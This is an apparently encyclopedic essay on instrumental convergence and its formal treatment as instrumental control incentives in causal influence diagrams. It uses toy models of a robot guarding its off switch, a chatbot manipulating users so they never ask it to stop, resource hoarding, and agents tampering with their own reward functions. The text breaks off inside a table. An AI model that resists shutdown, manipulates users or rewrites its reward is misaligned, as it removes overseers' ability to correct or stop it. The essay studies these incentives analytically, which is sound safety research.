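# Instrumental control incentives as a formal account of instrumental convergence

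## The claim that different goals share subgoals, and the diagrams used to model it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would, if capable enough, pursue some of the same subgoals. A subgoal is instrumental when the agent values it as a means to something else. A chess program and a program that schedules hospital appointments have very different purposes, but neither can do its job while it is off, and both may do better with more computing time. If the thesis is right, people can predict something about an AI system's behaviour without knowing its goals, which is why the thesis is so important in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. Its best-known statements are in ordinary prose, but researchers have since proposed a mathematical concept close to it, the instrumental control incentive, which they define on a kind of graph called a causal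 influence diagram.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", by which he means "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008.

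*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of the ten-minute version he gave at a workshop after the conference, defines an intelligent system as one that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. The argument doesn't depend on what the goal is, or on whether the system uses neural networks, theorem provers or something else. A powerful enough system can also change its own software or hardware. An improvement to its algorithms would help it for the rest of its existence, so self-improvement is attractive for nearly any goal. But a botched change that subtly altered the goal would do damage for just as long, so the system has reason to make its goals explicit and to model itself carefully before it changes anything.

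Omohundro's next step draws on economics, where a utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. On his reading of a theorem, an agent either behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function or is open to losing resources for nothing. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore spends time and energy going round in circles. He argues that a system that inspects its own structure would remove such flaws where the repair takes few enough resources, and so would come to resemble the rational agent of economic theory. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney also works with agents that maximize expected utility, but he assumes this and is sceptical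 of attempts to derive it from the threat of sure losses.

The better-known drives follow quickly from utility maximization. Judged by its present utility function, an agent does best if its future versions maximize the same function, so it will protect the function from change. Omohundro allows three exceptions: a utility function that refers to its own stored contents, one so large that storing its rarely used parts takes more resources than they are worth, and a conflict in which an agent deters attackers by visibly coming to value retribution. The agent will also protect the way it measures utility. A chess robot whose utility is the number in its register of games won can raise that number without playing, but a robot whose utility depends on actual games gains nothing by doing so. A robot can't play chess when it is off, so it will act to stay on. More space, time, free energy and matter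 help with almost any goal, which gives the agent a drive to acquire resources and, in the paper's fuller list, another to use them efficiently. Omohundro's later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), ties these last two drives directly to expected utility, because more resources usually make better outcomes possible.

### Bostrom's thesis and its parts

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) kept the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, even though filing them serves many human ends. He paired the idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent values for its own sake. An AI system might care only about counting grains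 of sand, for example, but the instrumental convergence thesis would still let us say something about its behaviour.

Bostrom discusses five kinds of convergent instrumental value, and he qualifies nearly all of them:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more for it by being around. For software that copies itself freely, the survival of any one copy may matter little.
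- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent is more likely to serve its present goals later if it still has them. Bostrom lists exceptions much like Omohundro's, including storage costs and the need to make credible commitments.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, though an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need of its own intelligence.
- **Technological perfection.** This means more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values, once the agent has counted the cost of developing and learning them.
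- **Resource acquisition.** Mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. An agent that arrives after its rivals have taken everything within reach may still find expansion pointless.

Bostrom's list overlaps heavily with Omohundro's, but it has no separate entry for protecting the measurement of utility, and Bostrom does not treat the move towards economic rationality as a general tendency. He notes that an agent may have little reason to fix its incoherent beliefs if it does not expect a clever bookmaker to exploit them.

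His official statement of the thesis combines several claims in one sentence, and anyone formalizing it has to decide what to do with each claim.

The claim that different goals share subgoals rests on the idea that some things are useful as means, in that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". The comparison is between having the thing and not having it, and it leaves out what the agent must give up to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow warns that such a claim can be true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful to everybody, but in the same sense that a free birthday candle is.

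Bostrom claims this usefulness for "a wide range of final goals", not all of them. Gallow imagines an agent whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery. Saying how wide the range is requires a way to measure sets of goals, so both Gallow and Tarsney suppose that the goal is drawn at random. Tarsney requires that the draw favour no outcome over any other in advance. The question is then how likely a goal drawn in this way is to make a given subgoal worth pursuing.

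The thesis is also about "a wide range of situations", which are harder to treat in the same way. Gallow has a natural way to spread probabilities over desires but knows of none for the decisions an agent might face. Yet much depends on the situation, as Bostrom acknowledges. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

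Bostrom infers from this that the convergent values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Gallow and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both separate this conclusion from the claims before it and deny that it follows from them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he would probably fail. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources with far fewer drawbacks than people face. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis does not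 entitle us to do.

Gallow and Thorstad are right that a thing's being good to have does not imply that it is worth pursuing. It is less clear how much this weakens Bostrom's argument. He considers drawbacks when he discusses technology and cognition, and he argues at length that resources in space would keep getting easier to acquire. The weakness is in the word "implying", because Bostrom uses it to move from value to pursuit without mentioning drawbacks. Thorstad adds that arguments for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Bostrom's sentence does not settle how far agents would go.

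### Causal models and interventions

The phrase "would increase the chances" is about what would happen if something were different. A record of how often well-resourced agents succeed would not establish such a claim, because the resources and the success might have a common cause. Structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, are a tool for claims of this kind.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the following version. A model contains *endogenous* variables, which are the ones of interest, and for each of these an *exogenous* variable that stands for whatever the model leaves out. The exogenous variables are the only source of randomness. They are independent of one another and follow a given probability distribution. Each endogenous variable has a structural function that computes its value from its direct causes (its parents)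 and its exogenous variable. No variable may cause itself, directly or indirectly. The values of the exogenous variables therefore determine the values of all the endogenous ones.

An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves the other functions unchanged. The model then gives the values the other variables would take if someone set *X* to *x* directly.

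### Causal influence diagrams

A model of an agent must include choices and goals as well as causes. A causal influence diagram is a graph of arrows without loops, with separate nodes for decisions, utilities and ordinary variables, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes. An arrow into an ordinary variable or a utility shows a direct cause, while an arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before it chooses. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows.

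Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument for self-protection to a chess player for whom being off means playing no chess, and that case makes a small diagram. Let *A* be whether an operator approaches the robot's off switch, *D* the robot's decision to guard the switch or simply play on, *R* whether the robot keeps running, and *U* its utility, the number of games it plays that day. The arrows are:

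```
A → D    the robot sees whether the operator is approaching
A → R    an operator who reaches the switch turns the robot off
D → R    guarding the switch keeps the robot on
D → U    guarding takes time away from chess
R → U    only a running robot plays
```

The graph shows which variables depend directly on which, but not how. A structural causal influence model adds the probabilities and a function for every variable except the decision. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose the operator approaches with probability 0.2, and let *A* = 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise. Let *D* = 1 if the robot guards the switch and 0 if it plays on. The robot runs (*R* = 1) unless the operator approaches and finds the switch unguarded, in which case *R* = 0. A robot that runs all day plays ten games, or nine if it spends time on guard, so *U* = *R* × (10 − *D*).

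The decision has no function of its own until the agent chooses one, and that function is its policy. A policy fixes what the agent does for each thing it might observe, and it may involve chance. Adding a policy turns the influence model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can compute expected utility and carry out interventions. An optimal policy is one whose expected utility no other policy exceeds. If a model has several utility nodes, the agent maximizes the expected value of their sum. The robot has four policies that do not involve chance:

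| Policy | Expected number of games |
|---|---|
| Always play on | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| Always guard | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 = 9 |
| Guard only if the operator approaches | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8 |
| Guard only if the operator stays away | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2 |

Guarding only when the operator approaches is optimal. Choosing randomly among policies cannot do better, because that only averages the figures in the table.

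The same model shows how an intervention differs from an observation. If the robot always plays on, an onlooker who sees it still running at the end of the day can conclude that the operator never came, because otherwise it would be off. If an engineer instead disconnects the switch, that is the intervention do(*R* = 1). The operator still approaches with probability 0.2, but the approach no longer has any effect, so the expected number of games rises from 8 to 10. Whether staying on is useful to the robot depends on this effect of the intervention, not on what the onlooker can infer.

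Many different models fit one graph, and their optimal policies can differ. For example, the utility could change so that the robot scores 9.5 as compensation when someone switches it off, while every arrow stays the same. When the operator approaches, guarding the switch now yields 9 and playing on yields 9.5, so the optimal policy changes from guarding the switch to leaving it alone.

Everitt and colleagues use an example with nearly the same structure, but without the observation. A recommender system chooses which posts to show, the posts influence a user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together determine how often the user clicks. They consider only models with one decision, but they can treat the choice of an entire policy for a long sequence of actions as a single decision.

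### What the formal notion is meant to clarify

The case for studying incentives in such models is similar to Bostrom's case for his thesis. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) aim to predict an agent's behaviour, imperfectly, without knowing how it works inside, by assuming it is smart enough to do what helps it attain its goals. They add that incentives depend on the environment. For example, a pilot has an incentive to reach a safe altitude, but the safe altitude differs between an aeroplane and a helicopter. A precise statement about incentives must therefore specify the environment's causal structure.

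When Ryan Carey and his co-authors later extended the 2021 paper, they made the link to Omohundro explicit. They write that a convergent instrumental goal "has not been formally defined" and that it is unclear how such goals relate to an agent's incentives or intent. They hope their concepts will clarify the idea, which they match with the instrumental control incentive. A variable has such an incentive when, under every optimal policy, changing the decision's effect on that variable alone would change expected utility. In 2025, Tarsney similarly saw no satisfactory general formalization of power, and he proposed one by a different route.

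The word "incentive" calls for some caution. Gallow observes that "the agent will be incentivised to achieve *G*" can mean that having *G* would be valuable to the agent, or that it would be rational for the agent to pursue *G*, and that people often argue for the first and then assume the second. A model with an optimal policy at least puts costs and benefits on one scale, as in the example of the robot and the lost game of chess. But each model has one utility function and one environment, while Bostrom's sentence covers a wide range of both, so the formal notion may match only part of his wording.

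## What an instrumental control incentive is

An agent has a use for controlling something only if its decision can change that thing and the change would affect its utility. An older concept, the "intervention incentive", required only the second condition. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues said an agent had this incentive on a variable whenever being able to set the variable at will would raise the agent's maximum expected utility, that is, whenever the variable had positive "value of control". Carey and colleagues objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could not cause it.

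Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019 that an agent can do nothing about a variable that its decision does not affect, just as people can do nothing about the strength of gravity. The definition of an instrumental control incentive includes this limit by covering only changes in a variable that the agent's decision could cause.

### Changing one effect of a decision

Carey and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects the test results partly through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, we can imagine that the lecture is not online but attendance is what it would have been if it were. The test result in this mixed situation is a *nested counterfactual*, in which one hypothetical supplies the input for another.

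In general, computing `U_{X_d}` takes two steps. The first is to find `X_d`, the value that the variable *X* would have taken under some alternative decision *d*, with all the chance factors unchanged. The second is to set *X* to that value and work out the utility, keeping the agent's actual decision everywhere else.

The chess robot with the off switch provides a numerical example. Its only optimal policy is to guard the switch when the operator approaches, which leaves time for nine games instead of ten, and to play on otherwise. If the operator approaches, the robot guards the switch, keeps running and plays nine games. Had it played on, the operator would have turned it off. The nested counterfactual keeps the robot's decision to guard the switch but sets its state to "off", as it would have been had the robot played on. The robot then plays no games, so its utility is 0 instead of the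 actual 9.

Suppose the operator stays away. The robot keeps playing and finishes ten games. It would also have kept running if it had stood guard, so setting *R*, the variable for whether the robot runs, to the value it would have had under guarding changes nothing. The nested counterfactual utility is 10, the same as the actual utility. The robot's influence over whether it runs therefore matters only when the operator approaches.

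### The definition

Everitt and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* in a given decision context, meaning a given set of observations, if the following holds under every optimal policy:

```
E[ U_{X_d} | context ]  ≠  E[ U | context ]
```

The right-hand side is the agent's actual expected utility in that context. The left-hand side is what it would be if *X* took the value it would have under *d*, while the decision's effects that don't go through *X* stayed the same. Statisticians who study how causes work through intermediate variables call the difference between the two sides a natural indirect effect.

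The formula doesn't specify which *d* it means. It can't mean every *d*, because one value of *d* is the decision the agent makes anyway, and for that value the two sides are equal. A year earlier, Carey and colleagues had stated the condition in full. For every optimal policy, there must be a context with positive probability and an alternative decision for which the two sides differ. This allows the context to vary between optimal policies, but that makes no difference when there is only one decision, because the agent chooses separately for each context. If every context had an optimal choice that left the two sides equal, a policy made up of those choices would also be optimal and would leave them equal in every context, violating the condition.

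The words "every optimal policy" matter more. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that can tell whether a user likes comedy or drama and scores one point if the user watches what it shows. The user will watch anything that matches this preference and anything addictive, so the recommender can do equally well by showing either.

Their example can be extended with a variable for whether the user gets hooked, on the assumption that addictive content works only by hooking people. Under the addictive policy, a user who did not get hooked would stop watching, and the score would drop from 1 to 0. Under the matching policy, the user watches either way. Since the variable makes no difference under one of the optimal policies, there is no control incentive on it. A recommender that maximizes its score may still hook its users, because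 the absence of a control incentive guarantees only that the agent *can* do as well without using its influence on the variable.

### Reading a graph for possible incentives

The definition applies to a full model, with functions and probabilities. Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem for cases where only the graph is available. A graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility. "Admits" means that at least one model with that graph has the incentive.

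In the lecturer's case, attendance passes the test. The number of graduate students in the class fails because the lecturer's decision doesn't affect it, even though it affects attendance. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper also fail, because they neither depend on the decision nor influence the test results. A utility node passes whenever the decision can affect it, so clicks pass for a recommender that is scored by clicks. The user opinions that the recommender's posts influence also pass.

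A missing path rules out the incentive. If no directed path leads from the decision to *X*, then *X* has the same value under any decision, so `X_d` is *X*. If no directed path leads from *X* to a utility, then changing *X* does not change the utility. In both cases `U_{X_d}` equals *U* however the chance factors turn out, so the two expectations are equal. This argument does not depend on the functions in the model or on the agent's policy, so it covers every model with that graph.

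The other half of the theorem is much weaker, and a single model with the incentive is enough to prove it. In one such model, the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1. If *X* instead had the value it takes when the decision is 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0, and the utility would be 0 instead of 1.

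Other models with the same graph may have no such incentive. For example, if the chess robot's operator always gives up before reaching the switch, the robot runs no matter what it does, so it has no incentive to control whether it runs. The theorem also does not establish how often a path comes with an incentive.

Writers in this field easily slip from saying that a graph "admits" an instrumental control incentive to saying that a variable or agent "has" one. Everitt and colleagues do this when they find that user opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks and write that the variable "has" an instrumental control incentive. The slip is more consequential in *MONA* (2025), a paper about training agents to optimize only one step ahead. *MONA* correctly quotes the theorem as a lemma about what a graph admits, but then states as its main result that an agent trained by the new method "has"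 a control incentive on the state and rewards that immediately follow its action but not on later ones, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent "has" one on all later states and rewards too. The proof does support the claim that matters for safety, which is that the new agent lacks a control incentive on later states and rewards. It does not show that either agent has the incentives attributed to it, only that the graphs permit them.

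### An inequality without a direction

The definition uses "≠" where a reader might expect "<". This has odd consequences, which are easiest to see in very small models like the invented ones below.

A robot can charge its battery (*D* = 1) or not (*D* = 0), and the battery level *X* equals *D*. Its utility is *U* = 2 + 3*X* − *D*, since a charged battery adds 3 and the time lost to charging subtracts 1. Charging gives 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 and not charging gives 2, so the robot charges. To test for a control incentive on the battery, we keep the decision to charge but set the battery to the level it would have had without charging. The robot still loses the time but gets no charge, so its utility is `U_{X_0}` = 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. Since 1 differs from 4, there is a control incentive on the battery, as expected.

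The example also shows how an instrumental control incentive differs from the older notion, value of control. Suppose charging carries no penalty, so that *U* = 2 + 3*X*. The robot charges and gets 5, the most it could get even if it could set the battery level directly, so the value of control is zero. But the utility would fall to 2 if the battery had the level that goes with not charging, so the instrumental control incentive remains. At the level of graphs, the new notion applies to fewer variables than the old one, but in a particular model it can apply where the old one does not.

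A second robot can take a fast road (*D* = 1) or a slow one (*D* = 0). The fast road wears down the robot's tyres, so the wear *X* equals *D*, and the utility is *U* = 10*D* − *X*. The fast road gives 10 − 1 = 9 and the slow road gives 0, so the robot takes the fast road. If it took the fast road but had the tyre wear of the slow one, it would get `U_{X_0}` = 10 − 0 = 10. Since 10 differs from 9, there is a control incentive on tyre wear. But the robot isn't trying to wear out its tyres, and would be better off if the fast road didn't wear them down.

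A third robot is like the first except that charging lowers its utility by 4, perhaps because the charging point is far away. Its utility is *U* = 2 + 3*X* − 4*D*. Charging would give 1 and staying put gives 2, so the robot leaves its battery empty. If it stayed put and somehow had the full battery, it would get `U_{X_1}` = 5. There is again a control incentive on the battery, even though the best policy is not to charge it. This illustrates Gallow's distinction between what is good to have and what is worth pursuing, since a control incentive can be present when only the first holds.

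The researchers who use the definition know that it covers gains as well as losses. Carey and colleagues read the inequality as a sign that controlling *X* could help the agent or that the agent would be worse off without that control, and Ward and colleagues write that optimal policies would "benefit (or suffer)". But Everitt and colleagues justify the word "instrumental" by describing control of *X* as a tool for achieving utility, a description that fits the first robot's battery but not the second robot's tyres.

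The definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes some side effects. If all optimal policies leave dirt on the floor and no utility depends on the floor, there is no control incentive on it. Carey and his co-authors later introduced a separate concept, the impact incentive, for such cases. Tyre wear is also a side effect in the ordinary sense, but it meets the condition because it lowers the utility.

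### Intent

Replacing "≠" with "<" would deal with the tyres and the expensive charge. A more thorough remedy is to ask about the agent's reasons. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone who does something in order to affect an outcome would not do it if it had no effect on that outcome.

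In their example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail. He would not plant the bomb if it had no effect on Rufus, but he would still plant it if it had no effect on Sibella. So he intends to kill Rufus, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

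If Louis instead gains 50 from each death, the simple idea wrongly implies that he intends neither. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The formal definition therefore uses sets of variables. An agent intends to affect every variable in a set if fixing them all at the values its action gives them would make some other action at least as good as the one it chose, and fixing only some of them would not. Here, the set contains both deaths, so Louis intends both.

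Carey and his co-authors call this *additive* intent because the test adds the better policy's effect on *X* to a worse policy and checks whether the worse policy then does at least as well. They also propose a *subtractive* form, which starts from the better policy, gives *X* the value it would have had under the worse one, and checks whether the utility falls at least to the worse policy's level. The subtractive form is closer to the control incentive because both are defined by the same change to the same policy. A control incentive requires only that the change make some difference to the utility, while subtractive intent requires a loss big enough to remove the agent's reason for preferring its policy.

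The three robots need only four numbers each:

| | Cheap charge | Fast road | Expensive charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the best decision | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Utility of the other decision | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Best decision, with *X* from the other | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Other decision, with *X* from the best | 5 | −1 | −2 |
| Control incentive on *X*? | yes | yes | yes |
| Additive intent? | yes | no | no |
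| Subtractive intent? | yes | no | no |

There is a control incentive if the third row differs from the first. Additive intent requires the fourth row to be at least as high as the first, and subtractive intent requires the third row to be no higher than the second. Both forms keep the cheap charge and drop the worn tyres, and they also drop the charge that isn't worth its price. (*U* is itself a variable, but fixing it would be enough without *X*, so the ban on unnecessary members keeps *X* from getting in that way.)

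Intent also excludes some welcome effects that a control incentive with "<" would include. Suppose a robot loses 5 points of value by making a trip to a depot, gains 10 by delivering a parcel, and gains 3 because the trip also charges its battery. The trip yields 8 and staying at home yields 0. The charge adds value, but the robot would go without it, because the trip would still yield 5. Without the parcel, the trip would yield −2 and the robot would stay at home. On both forms of intent, the robot therefore goes in order to deliver the parcel, not to charge its battery.

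The two forms always agree on *X* when utility is the sum of one term for *X* and another for the decision, as it is for the robots in the table. The term for *X* then cancels, and each test reduces to whether the alternative decision is at least as good in its other effects. The two forms can disagree when the terms interact. An example is the variant in which the chess robot scores 9.5 when someone switches it off, if we also assume that time spent on guard does not reduce this score. When the operator approaches, the robot does best to keep playing and let the operator switch it off, since guarding yields only 9.

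Guarding would yield 9.5, the same as playing on, if it also ended with the robot off, so the robot intends to be off by the additive test. If the robot could play on and still keep running, it would score 10, more than 9.5, so it does not intend to be off by the subtractive test. The subtractive answer seems better here, since the robot would rather have gone on playing.

Intent also depends on which alternatives an action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Daniel, a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic at 1. He can fund either five schools and four clinics or two schools and five clinics, with an overhead of 1 either way. He picks the first programme, for a utility of 8. If the number of schools were fixed at five, the second programme would give him 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch. If the number of clinics were fixed at four, the second programme would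 give him only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, and he would not switch. So when his choice is compared with all his options, he intends to support schools but not clinics, which is absurd, whereas he intends both when it is compared only with doing nothing. The modeller has to choose this reference set, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest a natural default action, sometimes together with whatever society regards as the moral choice.

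### Which notion fits the word "subgoal"

A subgoal is normally a particular state of affairs, such as a full battery, whereas a control incentive applies to a variable, such as the battery level, and doesn't specify which level the agent would like. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's concept of intending to influence a variable has the same limitation. Ward and colleagues illustrate it with a robotic surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. The surgeon intends to influence whether the patient lives, but this doesn't show whether it hopes to save the patient or wants to kill them.

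Their own definition concerns outcomes. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good if it were also guaranteed to produce that outcome. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy his neighbour's car, which burns as well. If he felt a little guilty about the car, there would be a control incentive on it, as there is on the tyres, but he still would not intend to destroy it.

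They apply the same idea to a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off before the coffee is ready. Each of these is an intended outcome, since the robot would skip any step that was sure to happen anyway. This is very close to what Omohundro had in mind. Everitt and colleagues similarly conceded in 2021 that an earlier version of intent, by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, was more refined than their own notion because it included only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does. They added that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had not properly formalized it.

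Intent is therefore the better match if a subgoal is something an agent pursues, as in the conclusion of Bostrom's thesis. But the thesis begins with a weaker claim, that certain things would be useful to have, however hard they are to get. A full battery is useful in this sense to the robot with the distant charging point, because with one it would get 5 instead of 2. The control incentive captures this usefulness and intent does not, so with a direction added, it would be a reasonable way to formalize Bostrom's premise.

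Intent also requires more information, namely a reference set and a model of what the agent believes, whereas a control incentive depends on how things really are. A robot that drives to a broken charging point, believing that it works, intends to charge its battery there. In a model of the actual situation, the trip has no effect on the battery, so there is no control incentive.

The choice between the two notions matters less to someone who has only a graph. Ward and colleagues proved that the graph test for intent is the same as the test for control incentives, and Carey and his co-authors extended the result to the subtractive form. If no path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility, fixing *X* changes nothing, so it can neither make a worse policy as good as a better one nor make the better one worse. A missing path therefore rules out both notions. If there is a path, the graph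 can't show whether *X* is something the agent seeks, like the cheap charge, or something it puts up with, like the worn tyres.

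## Omohundro's and Bostrom's subgoals as variables in a graph

Applying the graph test to Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists requires choosing a variable for each subgoal, then looking for a path from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's utility. Survival and resources are fairly easy to represent as variables. Goal preservation needs a variable that most models of a task leave out, and a few of Omohundro's items don't correspond to any variable. The modeller's choices matter for every subgoal, because Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that control incentives can be read correctly from a diagram only if its arrows reflect the full causal structure of the environment.

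### Survival

The variable for survival is whether the agent is running. It lies between the agent's present decision and anything the agent could achieve later. The chess robot had such a variable, but its operator approached the switch for reasons the robot could not affect. In practice, people decide whether to shut a system down partly based on what it does. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model this with a highly competent future chatbot whose developers train it to maximize the time a person spends interacting with it. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it can ignore the request and open a new chat window.

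Their general shutdown problem has a path from a first decision to the human's request, from there to a second decision, then to whether the system shuts down, and finally to the human's utility. The chatbot version is small enough to state in full:

```
L   whether the user values the conversation (1 or 0, equally likely)
M   first decision: manipulate the user (1) or not (0)
H   the user's request: carry on (1) or shut down (0)
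    H = L without manipulation, H = 1 − L with it
O   second decision: carry on (1) or shut down (0)
S   whether the chatbot keeps running: S = O
U   the user's utility: U = S × (2L − 1)
```

A running chatbot is therefore worth 1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to one who doesn't, and a chatbot that has shut down is worth 0 to both. If the chatbot obeys users without manipulating them, it runs only for those who want it, and the user's expected utility is 1/2. The expected utility is also 1/2 if the chatbot manipulates every user and then does the opposite of what they ask.

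*U* is the user's utility, not the chatbot's. To find the chatbot's incentives, we can add a variable *T* for the time spent talking and set *T* = *S*. The chatbot then does best by continuing regardless of the user's request, which gives *T* = 1. If it chose to continue but *S* took the value it would have had under shutdown, *T* would be 0. So the chatbot has a control incentive on *S*. It has none on the request *H*, because it ignores requests and *T* is the same whatever the user asks.

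Now suppose the developers force the chatbot to obey, so that *O* = *H*, and leave it only the first decision. If it can't tell which users value the conversation, manipulation doesn't help, because it makes the contented users leave and the discontented ones stay, and *T* averages 1/2 either way. There is no control incentive on *H*, even though *H* is on a path to *T*. If the chatbot can tell, it manipulates only the users who would otherwise leave, so it always keeps running, and there is a control incentive on both *H* and *S*. The user's expected utility drops from 1/2 to 0, because half of the users are stuck in a conversation they don't want.

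Obedience alone thus gives the chatbot a reason to influence the request, which it had no need to do before. Carey and Everitt therefore regard the user as in control only if the agent follows instructions fully and does not inappropriately influence the decision to disengage. They also describe how an agent could avoid shutdown more subtly by making itself indispensable. A well-informed user might then let it run only because switching it off would do so much damage.

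Carey and Everitt note that agents trained to optimize long-term reward often have an incentive to avoid shutdown because it would deprive them of future reward. In a graph, the variable for whether the agent is running has a path to every reward the agent could still earn, but none to rewards it has already received. How many goals give an agent this incentive is a separate question.

Carey and Everitt count the system as shut down only if any subagents it has created have also shut down. They separate the decision to obey from the shutdown, since an agent that has already launched other programs may no longer be able to stop them. These distinctions help address Bostrom's caveat that the survival of any one copy may matter little to software that copies itself. If two copies are running and either could do the whole job, switching off one does not affect the outcome, so there is no control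 incentive on that copy's state, but there can still be one on whether at least one copy runs. The variable that best fits "survival" is then whether something that serves the goal keeps running, even if the original agent does not.

### Resources

Carey and his co-authors mention Omohundro's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would have the convergent instrumental goals of surviving and gaining computing power, and they suggest viewing both as undesired control incentives. For computing power, money or energy, the variable is the amount the system has. The present decision can increase that amount, and later outcomes depend on it.

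In an influence model, each decision has a fixed set of options, whatever happened earlier. An agent without money can still choose to hire a machine, but the attempt will fail. A stock such as money therefore needs an arrow to the *outcome* of the later decision. An arrow from the stock to the decision means only that the agent knows how much it has.

In an invented example, an agent can spend its first day working, which yields 4 units of output, or earning money, which yields none. On the second day it can work by hand, which yields 3 units, or hire a machine, which yields 10 if it has money and nothing if it doesn't. Its best plan is to earn money and then hire the machine, for a total of 10. If it spent the first day earning but ended up with no money, and so worked by hand, it would produce only 3, so there is a control incentive on the money.

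But if the agent were certain to work by hand on the second day, it would do better to work on the first day too, for a total of 7. Having money it would not spend would not change that total. The control incentive at the first decision therefore depends on what the agent will do at the second. Similarly, the incentive to control a spare processor depends on whether a later program will use it.

Bostrom's technological perfection fits the same structure. Its variable is the output the agent can get from each unit of its stock, and this variable also has an arrow to the later outcome.

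### Keeping the same goal

An ordinary influence model can't represent goal preservation, because the utility function is part of the model and nothing the agent does within the model can alter it. In a real system, however, the reward function is usually a program on a computer that the agent may be able to access. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore includes the reward function in the graph, with a separate variable for the function in force at each time step.

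They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. This definition specifies the direction in which the agent would want to change a variable, which a control incentive does not. They use the graph test to find such goals, but say only that an agent "may" have them.

Their main example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user stands on one of the squares and corrects the function if the agent passes. The agent can also change the function itself, because one square switches the reward for each rock between −1 and 1, and another does the same for diamonds.

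A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes the total reward it will observe, with each reward calculated by the function in force when it arrives. Its best strategy is to set the rewards for rocks and diamonds to 1 and collect both. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the reward function, but the incentive is to change the function, the opposite of what Omohundro predicted. This incentive disappears only in special cases, such as when the function already gives every state the maximum reward.

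Omohundro had in mind an agent that judges the future by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues trace a design of this kind to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an agent should use its current reward function to evaluate the futures it simulates. Such an agent gains nothing directly from changing to a function that assigns higher rewards. But it will choose its later actions using whatever function it has then, and it may or may not account for this when it plans.

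A simplified version of the grid, with invented numbers, shows the difference. The agent's present function gives 1 point for each rock moved to the goal and nothing for diamonds. If the agent passes the user, it will have time to move five objects, but its function will change to reward only diamonds. If it goes round the user, it will have time for four objects and its function will stay the same. Two agents could judge these options, by their present function, as follows:

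| | Pass the user | Go round the user |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plans for what its later self will really choose | five diamonds, worth 0 | four rocks, worth 4 |
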